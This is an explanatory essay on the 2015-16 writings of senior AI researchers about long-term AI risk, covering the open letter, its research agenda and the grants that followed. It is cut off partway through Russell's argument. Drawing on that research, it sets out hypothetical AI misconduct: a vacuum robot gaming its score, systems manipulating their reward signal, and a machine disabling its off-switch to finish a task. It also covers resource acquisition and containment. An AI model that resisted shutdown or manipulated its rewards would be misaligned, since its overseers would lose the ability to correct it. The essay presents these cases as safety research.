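# What senior AI academics published about long-term AI risk in 2015 and 2016

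## The authors, the documents and the dispute they joined

In 2015 and 2016, several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) published their views on whether machines far more capable than those of the time could endanger humanity, a question their field had mostly left to philosophers, futurists and novelists. Long-term risk means this danger, as opposed to the harm that systems already in use or close to it can do. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that accompanied an open letter in January 2015. Later that year, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz wrote *Rise of Concerns About AI* for Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Russell also wrote essays for general readers. In September 2016, a committee led by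 Peter Stone issued the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project that publishes a panel's assessment of the field about every five years.

These authors joined an existing argument that had its own vocabulary and a founding text from 1965. AI researchers had already tried once to judge it as a group, in 2008 and 2009.

### The terms, and Good's argument

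A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested that "far" should mean surpassing the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Human-level AI is a much lower threshold, a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though authors define it differently.

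An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off an AI system. It might be brief and local, so it need not be an existential catastrophe, but the fear is that with a superintelligence it would become one. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that framed the Stanford project, noted that people had imagined loss of control happening in two ways, through a slow and "insidious course of refinement" or through a much faster evolution.

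The fast version is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and their ability rises very fast. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that if a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better again. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

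The later debate about control is about that proviso, but Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage just before it. Good opens his paper's abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not urging anyone to hold back.

Chalmers breaks the reasoning into three steps, which makes it easier to see what a sceptic has to deny. He argues that there will be human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to build the machines, or deliberate prevention. He gives loose timescales of "within centuries" for the first step and "within decades" for each of the others. He treats the last step as the key claim and supports it with Good's reasoning. The argument also assumes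 that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, and Chalmers grants that a critic might reject this at the outset.

He distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which people easily confuse with it. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines take over the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point. A faster machine is also not necessarily more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other.

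The conclusion that the outcome would be bad requires a further premise about what the machine would do with its abilities. Most of the writing after 2010 concentrated on this premise.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers observed that Good's article was little appreciated at the time and that the discussion had since moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Chalmers suspected that academics were put off because the subject seemed speculative. By then, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, had already looked at the subject.

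Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then the society's president, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Dietterich, Stone, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, but not Russell. The terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. They called for the panel to review and respond to concerns about a loss of human control, and to address the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety.

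The members split into three groups. One examined the pace of progress and fears about control, another examined nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and the third examined ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. The choice of place was partly symbolic, but Horvitz and Selman (2009) drew a distinction between the two meetings in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that the biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments, when the ability to alter genes was developing fast, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its practitioners openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

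The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The members still felt that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, classify its possible variants and estimate how likely and how dangerous each might be. The group on control also recommended that scientists tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why they themselves felt comfortable, and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

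The panel asked for both research and reassurance, so later writers could draw on whichever suited them. Its report is useful but limited evidence of expert opinion. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote or probability estimate. They mentioned a rationale for the scientists' comfort but did not explain it, so readers cannot test the scientists' scepticism against Good's argument step by step. They also introduced the subject as a concern of lay people, novelists and futurists, which fairly describes who was discussing it in 2009 but is not neutral.

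Press coverage did not convey the reassurance well. Horvitz, Selman and six other members, including Dietterich, were due to brief the field's main international conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to the programme of IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the New York Times ran a story headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", one of two press reports listed on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page.

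### The warnings of 2014

Selman, one of the panel's two chairs, described a change of mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years after the panel. He recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Since then, he reported, sentiment had changed "among a good fraction of AI researchers", though he gave no count and saw no consensus on what anyone should do. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work. For decades researchers had built methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the sights and sounds. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, was now supplying them. Selman added that the field had not predicted this. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and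 many researchers had given up on them before computers became fast enough.

The first prominent public warning of 2014 came partly from within the AI field. On 1 May, Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article in The Independent, prompted by a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Much of the article criticised how little was being done to prepare. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, humanity would do more than promise to leave the lights on, yet they could find little serious research on the dangers of AI outside four non-profit institutes. Russell, Hawking and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of one of the four (University of Cambridge, 2014), so they had a stake in the cause.

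That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the fullest account of the worry. Bostrom held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a premise Good's argument lacks, so a superintelligent machine need not be benevolent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* pairs this with the idea that acquiring resources would be useful to a machine with almost any goal. Even a program with a harmless-sounding aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could therefore come into conflict with people.

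The entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the subject to a much larger audience. In August he speculated on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* recounts. On 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he compared AI research to "summoning the demon" and, according to Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, called for an international regulatory framework. Answering a question from the audience, he guessed that AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). That remark made most headlines, which were less tentative than he was.

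Hawking's best-known remark was just as incidental. When an interviewer asked about the new software that helped him speak, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and people could not keep up. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from 2 December, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", though he too allowed that a machine beyond human intelligence might conceivably destroy them.

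Horvitz's 2014 memo gives the most candid account of why AI researchers felt they had to respond to public anxiety about a loss of control. He asked how this anxiety, which some considered premature or mistaken, might bring about "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He thought patients were already dying because of delays in putting existing AI to use in medicine, and that the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns others had raised. Still, he wrote that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and suggested that studies might do this by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. Such studies would take more work than a public relations exercise needs, though a cynic could still read the memo as a field protecting its funding.

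Regulation was a more immediate worry. In his 2015 paper *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation, perhaps for restricting advanced AI to a small set of government-approved researchers. Readers disagreed about what Bostrom had said. Miles Brundage thought highly of Bostrom's book, but in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review for the journal Futures, he complained that "mischaracterizations of his ideas" and of his endorsers' ideas abounded. If researchers said nothing, the press, and perhaps legislators, would rely on slogans.

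### Who the authors were

Russell was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in late August 2016, after most of his writing from these two years had appeared. Of his co-authors on the research agenda, Dewey was a fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Tegmark was an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the open letter.

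Dietterich was a professor at Oregon State University and a leading figure in machine learning. He was president of AAAI when his article with Horvitz appeared. Horvitz directed Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond. He had been AAAI president before Dietterich, had convened the 2008–09 panel and had proposed the hundred-year study to Stanford. Stone, who chaired that study's first panel, was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on robots that learn and teams of software agents.

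Their standing mattered because the usual reply to the warnings of 2014 was that the people giving them did not build AI. Critics could say that of Hawking and Musk, but not of Russell, whose textbook had taught a generation of students, or of Dietterich and Horvitz, who had both served as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their reassurances also carried more weight than those of a company with products to sell, although Horvitz worked for one, Microsoft. But understanding the systems of 2015 did not necessarily make them good at predicting those of 2040. By Selman's own account, experts had just failed to foresee the largest advance in their field for decades.

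Russell's main essays for general readers were a short piece for the website Edge, which asks scientists and writers one question a year, and a longer one for Scientific American. The last two documents are opinion articles in MIT Technology Review. Etzioni, a member of the 2008–09 panel who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote the first in September 2016. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in November.

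| Date | Text | Author | Venue | Audience | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | Russell and colleagues | Issued with the open letter; printed in AI Magazine, volume 36, number 4 (2015) | AI researchers and funders | Research agenda |
| January 2015 | Answer to "What do you think about machines that think?" | Russell | Edge | General readers | Essay |
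| October 2015 | *Rise of Concerns About AI* | Dietterich and Horvitz | Communications of the ACM | Computer scientists | Opinion article |
| June 2016 | *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* | Russell | Scientific American | General readers | Essay |
| September 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | AI100 study panel, chaired by Stone | Stanford University | The public, industry, governments and AI researchers | Committee report |
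| September 2016 | *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* | Etzioni | MIT Technology Review | Readers interested in technology | Opinion article |
| November 2016 | *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* | Dafoe and Russell | MIT Technology Review | Readers interested in technology | Opinion article, in reply to Etzioni |

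## The open letter's research priorities for robust and beneficial AI

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is the most technical of these texts. It is also associated with the most names, but those thousands of people signed a separate open letter of about 400 words. The paper's passages on self-improving machines and resistance to shutdown have no counterpart in the letter.

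### The Puerto Rico conference and the letter

Both documents came out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the conference and 79 people took part. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Russell, Horvitz and Selman were on the organising committee, along with all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

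The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the conference programme. After a morning of overview talks, the conference held one session each on the economy, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers headed the intelligence-explosion session "science or fiction?" and gave it to Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk.

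The institute counts the research agenda among the conference's three big results, along with the letter and a $10 million gift from Musk. The writing had started before the conference. The January draft by Russell and colleagues cites a web page they last checked on 27 November 2014. They probably brought a text to San Juan and revised it with the people there; they credit Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, among others, with feedback. A participant noted on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) that the letter also circulated at the conference.

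The letter has four paragraphs, and the first two are almost word for word the agenda's introduction. Signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would affect society more and more, that research on making it robust and beneficial was "both important and timely", and that there were concrete problems to start on immediately. Russell and colleagues' most pointed sentence, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is hard to oppose.

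The letter contains nothing about superintelligence, human-level AI, extinction or loss of control. It gives no dates and does not propose slowing or regulating anything. Its closest references to the long-term debate are a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls" and an approving mention of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Signatories pointed to the attached agenda for "many examples" of the research they wanted, but that is much weaker than endorsing each example.

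Later descriptions of the letter were looser. In AI Magazine, Russell and colleagues wrote that it had collected its signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". The Future of Life Institute told grant applicants in *An International Request for Proposals* that the letter summed up the institute's position well. Within a few lines of describing the letter, the institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) repeats a claim that signatories had not endorsed by signing: the 2014 Independent article's warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history.

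The letter's mild wording helps explain why people with such different views signed it. The signatories included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit focused on the dangers of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, also signed, as did Etzioni, who argued in print the next year that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

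Press reports missed how mild the letter was. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, published the same week, called the letter and the agenda "remarkably even-handed" and accused the BBC of running a false headline about them. One of the people behind the letter complained on Edge that scaremongering was nearly drowning out the call for a sober research agenda.

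Russell and colleagues reported "nearly 7,000" signatures when AI Magazine reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue, and "over 8,000" in a copy of the agenda they posted in February 2016. The institute's annual report from the same month gives 8,600. These totals include people outside AI research. The magazine's editor noted that signatories described themselves as filmmakers, futurists, artists and health-care professionals, among other things. The first few dozen names are better evidence about the field than the total. Russell signed first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman.

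### What changed between January and December

The draft linked from the open letter is dated 23 January 2015, shortly after the letter's release. The version most people cite appeared in AI Magazine, AAAI's quarterly, on 31 December, according to the journal's record for Russell and colleagues. The two versions have the same structure, and the half on long-term research is nearly identical.

The most noticeable edits to the short-term half concern weapons. In January the authors asked how armies could fit lethal autonomous weapons into a chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". By December they wanted responsibility to "remain associated with specific human actors", and they also asked whether such weapons would become the favourite tool of oppressors or terrorists. Between the two versions, Russell helped to launch a second open letter, which called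 for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The authors also cut a passage on guarantees for the performance of machine-learning algorithms, although a sentence in the long-term half still refers to it.

Russell and colleagues completely rewrote the ending for the magazine version. The January draft closes with the hope that AI will be robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". The magazine version instead responds to some people, whom they did not name, who had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues wrote that "we vigorously contest this characterization". They argued that AI's growing abilities plainly increase its potential effect on society and that AI researchers have a duty to make that effect a good one, and they believed that this was possible.

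That is a fair answer to an accusation about motives. It is a weaker answer to the practical worry in Horvitz's 2014 memo, that public anxiety might slow down valuable research, because people can cause a panic without opposing AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added money to the programme that followed, listed "counterproductive regulation" as a possible side effect of any work in this field, but on balance it expected such work to make bad regulation less likely.

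### The four parts of robustness

About half of the agenda is about the short term, and much of that half has little to do with machines going wrong. It covers which jobs will disappear and in what order, whether a basic income would help, how to protect privacy, and who pays when a self-driving car crashes. The agenda notes that even if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits.

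The technical core is a list of research areas for robust AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Russell and colleagues divided the problem into four, according to how a system can fail:

- Verification is proving that a system meets its formal specification. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is whether a system that meets its specification also behaves as people want. ("Did I build the right system?")
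- Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by people who have no authority over the system.
- Control is keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Verification was already a mature branch of computer science. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses seL4, the core of an operating system, as its main example. The developers of seL4 had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The hope was that engineers could build AI on such foundations and then verify the AI's own design part by part, combining guarantees about the components into one about the whole.

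Proving that a system behaves correctly is harder for AI than for an operating system, for two reasons. First, ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour is known exactly, whereas a robot works in surroundings its designers know only partly. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests the more modest goal of proving that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. Second, if a system learns from experience, a proof about its original code does not establish how it will behave later.

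Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for learned systems, such as "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε". Russell and colleagues objected that these guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and need "prohibitively large" samples even there. For example, under the simplest textbook bound, a learner that chooses among N possible rules and finds one that fits all its training data needs about (ln N + ln 1/δ)/ε independent examples. A small neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules, so ln N is about 22 million. For an error of at most 1 per cent, the bound requires about 2.2 billion examples. Networks often work well with far fewer, but this bound does not explain why and cannot guarantee that they will.

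### The verification theorem and the vacuum cleaner

Even a perfect proof leaves the problem of validity. The agenda gives the form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system for which such a theorem has been proved can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, so that the behaviour breaks the requirements, or the behaviour may meet the requirements ψ and still be something nobody wanted.

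The example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its container. Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt and the robot earns a point for every gram it picks up. Cleaning the room once earns at most 100 points. If the robot then tips the dirt back onto the floor and picks it up again, it earns another 100 points each time, so it scores highest by repeating this indefinitely. The robot is working as specified, and a proof that it picks up as much dirt as possible would be correct. The mistake is in ψ, which should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

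The designers of a robot with the corrected requirement might prove that it leaves the floor clean (ψ) if the floor is dry and every small object on it is rubbish (φ). On a wet floor, φ is false, and ψ also fails because the robot's wheels slip and the dirt stays where it is. If there is an earring on the carpet, φ is false again, but ψ holds because the robot sucks up the earring and leaves the floor spotless. Russell and colleagues distinguish this kind of harm, which comes from meeting ψ while φ is false, from the harm caused by a requirement that is wrong in itself. The corrected requirement may itself be wrong, since a robot scored only on clean floors would do best by keeping people out of the room.

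"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" noted that software engineers often find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code. The paper argued that more proof will not solve this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" with which to compare the formal requirement ψ. Deciding what counts as good behaviour in each setting is partly an ethical question. It is also partly an engineering question, since a car that is about to crash can't use a standard that takes too long to compute.

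The short-term material on security and control is more routine. Verified low-level software would remove many of the flaws that attackers exploit, and machine learning could help detect intrusions and analyse malicious code, though attackers would use it too. The section on control discusses how a self-driving car should hand control back to its driver, and how to direct limited human attention to the decisions where it matters most.

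### The same four parts in the long term

Some AI researchers aim to build systems that learn with humanlike breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The long-term half of the paper argues that further research is worth doing now if there is a "nonnegligible" chance that they will succeed in the foreseeable future. It supports this claim with a comparison to home insurance and with Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine". It then returns to verification, validity, security and control, each of which raises different problems over the long term.

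The new problem for verification is a machine that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Suppose a machine will replace itself with a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. Because the successor is supposed to be more capable, the machine cannot check each of its actions in advance. It can establish only that the successor will follow the same rule and act only after proving, in the same formal system, that the action is safe. To conclude that the actions will be safe, the machine must therefore prove that whatever this formal system proves is true. That would include proving that the system is free of contradictions, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of sufficient strength.

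The gap matters because an inconsistent system could prove any action safe. The machine could give its successor a weaker formal system whose soundness it can prove, but each generation would then reason in a weaker system than the last. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would face it too.

How much the Gödel problem matters depends on whether anyone would build a self-improving machine that relies on proof, and researchers who won grants in the programme that followed the letter disagreed about this. One team proposed to implement partial solutions to the problem in software. In its summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, another team, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, argued that such proofs rest on such unrealistic assumptions about the world that they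 end up "not proving much at all". The Swiss team wanted machines that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supports. This approach avoids the logical problem but gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide, which is a serious loss if a single bad step could be irreversible.

Validity becomes the problem of value alignment, making a machine's objectives agree with what people want. A programmer can list the requirements for a vacuum cleaner, but Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for a machine acting across many areas of life. Their example was turning an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. They wrote that even a literal translation was far beyond anyone's ability and would work badly, because legislators write laws for judges who apply them flexibly. In the December version,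 they added that those judges "presumably" already have the background values that a machine may lack.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicts that a sufficiently capable system would try to "manipulate or directly control" the reward signal. This would be something like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt still follows its scoring rule, but a more capable one might learn to feed false readings to its own dirt sensor, and then no change to the rule would help.

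The alternative they found promising, which Russell developed at length in his own essays, is for the machine to learn values while it runs. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. The agenda's January draft, by Russell and colleagues, had the machine assume that the person it watches is a reinforcement learner. The December version required only that the person be "rational or nearly rational". This is more plausible but still a strong assumption, since a machine that assumes a smoker is nearly rational may conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

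The validity section also includes some problems that sound remote from engineering, such as how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of, or how it should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. Many of the references here are to technical reports from MIRI, so people who signed the letter were, knowingly or not, pointing to a research programme that most of the field had never engaged with.

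In the long term, security must also protect against the AI system itself. If researchers have not solved validity and control, it might be useful to run a powerful AI inside a "container" that limits what it can affect. If a container that can hold any AI proves too hard to build, Russell and colleagues suggested designing a particular system and its container together, so that each takes account of the other's weaknesses. They were unsure whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder overall, but thought defenders seemed to have the advantage from a cryptographic point of view.

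Control changes the most between the short term and the long term. In the short term, the problem is how a driver takes back the wheel from a self-driving car, which has no incentive to prevent this. In the long term, the system may have one. Suppose a machine scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.99 if it disables the switch and the effort takes 0.01 off its score. A machine with a task would therefore prefer to disable the switch if it understood that being off would stop it from finishing, even if it had no fear of death or survival instinct.

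The agenda calls avoiding shutdown a "natural subgoal", and a system would have the same reason to resist being repurposed or having its decision-making altered. Researchers call a system without these tendencies corrigible. Russell and colleagues considered work on corrigibility "tractable and useful", and suggested looking for utility functions or decision procedures under which a system would not try to avoid shutdown.

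Acquiring resources is another such subgoal, and the agenda counts information, safety from disruption and freedom of action as resources. It proposes studying when acquiring them would be the best strategy, and how this depends on factors such as how heavily a system discounts the future. Suppose a system can give up 1 unit of value now to acquire resources that return 10 units after 20 steps. If it values each step at 99 per cent of the one before, the return is worth about 8.2 units today, more than the 1 unit it gives up. If it values each step at 80 per cent of the one before, the return is worth only about 0.12 units, and acquiring the resources is not worthwhile. Heavy discounting might therefore make a system safer, although a system that discounted this heavily would also be useless for any long project.

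### "It has been argued"

The passages on long-term control and on resources both open with the words "It has been argued". The arguments came from Bostrom, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London. Russell and colleagues reported that all three expected very capable systems to become hard to control, and added that research on the problem "could be valuable".

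The agenda is most cautious about the intelligence explosion, which it discusses only at the end of its long-term half, in a passage made up largely of quotations. One comes from the AAAI panel's sceptical report. The other, from Horvitz's memo for the Stanford study, contains the agenda's only mention of a threat to humanity, phrased as a question about whether such outcomes are possible. Outside the quotations, the agenda says only that past and current projects have highlighted the subject as potentially worth researching.

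This makes sense in a document meant for wide support, because a sceptic can agree that people have made an argument, and even that someone should examine it, without accepting its conclusion. But it also makes the agenda weak evidence of what anybody believed, including the people who wrote it. Russell's views are much easier to find in the essays he wrote alone.

The authors did not distance themselves from every claim, however. Between the two uses of "It has been argued", they made the point about shutdown themselves, with citations but no hedge, writing that a system that selects the best actions for its task "would rationally avoid these changes". They also called it "likely" that capable systems will manipulate their rewards. These are two of the boldest technical claims in the agenda, and a reader looking only for the words "intelligence explosion" would miss them.

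### The grants of 2015

Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January, after attending the conference. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that had helped to organise the conference, published the news that day. Musk gave the letter as his reason. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", although the letter does not contain the word "safety".

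The Future of Life Institute then used the agenda to guide applicants, repeating its list of verification, validity, security and control almost verbatim in the call for proposals. But the institute gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities", including work on near-term problems if it was likely to be an important first step. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total.

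On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners and about $7 million in funding. Its annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, but the individual sums listed there add up to $6.7 million, and the institute's current page on the programme gives $6.5 million. Musk contributed $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

By the itemised list, 32 research projects received about $4.8 million, and four conferences and educational programmes about $450,000. The remaining $1.5 million went to a policy research centre under Bostrom, more than four times as much as any other grant. Some of the research projects match the parts of the agenda closely:

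| Part of the agenda | Project | Led by | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems | André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 |
| Verification of self-modifying systems | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 |
| Validity when assumptions fail | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 |
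| Value alignment | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 |
| Security | Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems | Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne | $98,532 |
| Control | Counterfactual Human Oversight | Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 |
| Corrigibility | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 |

Dietterich's project responds directly to the problem of a false φ. He wanted systems that behave cautiously when they meet "unknown unknowns", his term for features of the world that their designers had not anticipated. Christiano proposed a machine that does what its human operator would have done if involved, which would save the operator's time as long as the machine predicts correctly. A smaller project at Theiss Research gave another example of bad validity, alongside the vacuum cleaner. A program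 that writes other programs on request, asked for a word beginning with the letter a, might return just "a".

Only two of the 37 grant titles contain "superintelligence", and those two grants come to $350,000, about 5 per cent of the itemised total. Most of the research money went to academics working on problems that the field would have recognised anyway. The programme may have succeeded in drawing in mainstream researchers, or those researchers may have relabelled their existing work. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records a growing concern that researchers name a safety problem in their proposals and then carry on as before.

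The grants also involved many of the people who had worked on the agenda or the conference. Tegmark ran the institute that gave the grants, Dewey helped to administer them, and Russell won the largest research project. Rossi and Selman, who had helped to organise the conference, won grants too, as did several people who had commented on the agenda. Outside experts reviewed the applications, and Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged consistently on quality. Open Philanthropy's main regret about coverage was that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented". This was an awkward gap because deep learning was the reason many researchers had begun to take the subject seriously. Some strong applicants had withdrawn, perhaps because long proposals for small sums were not worth their time.

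By April 2017 the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy judged four of the projects especially likely to help the field grow and thought nine others promising, though it had low confidence in both judgements. The letter may have had more effect through the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science. Partly because of the letter, an official there contacted Russell, who persuaded the agency to put similar language into one of its own calls for proposals.

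Some topics on the agenda have since grown much more than others. Research on learning what people want became a large field, and by 2026 companies that build chatbots routinely trained them on human judgements of their answers, a method Christiano helped develop. Reward manipulation and resistance to shutdown were mostly theoretical concerns in 2015, but developers now test working models for both. Proofs about self-modifying agents remain a small specialism, and nobody has verified a large neural network the way engineers verified seL4.

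## Stuart Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective

When Russell wrote alone, he dropped most of the research agenda's hedges. From November 2014 to August 2016, he told scientists, policy staff and magazine readers essentially the same thing, that a machine that becomes very good at pursuing a badly specified objective can be dangerous even if it never becomes conscious or hostile.

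### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell set out the argument in a comment on Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI*, which Edge published on 14 November 2014. Lanier, a computer scientist, compared the belief in a coming superintelligence to a religion and thought it distracted people from a practical problem. He argued that a swarm of cheap killer drones would be equally deadly whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directed it, so he wanted society to worry about the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world.

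Edge invited replies of up to 500 words, and Russell called his "Of Myths and Moonshine". He agreed that many arguments for alarm were poor, especially those based on the growth of computing power or on machines spontaneously developing evil intentions. He complained that many of the other commentators had answered these arguments and ignored the better ones made by Omohundro and Bostrom. He did not claim to prove that AI would end the world, and thought it was enough to argue convincingly that the possibility was more than infinitesimal.

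The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted the central passages as a description of its own position. The argument has four premises:

1. AI researchers aim to make machines better at making decisions, and they are succeeding. A good decision in this technical sense is one with high expected utility, where a human designer supplies the utility function.
2. The designer's function may not match what humanity values, because human values are "(at best) very difficult to pin down".
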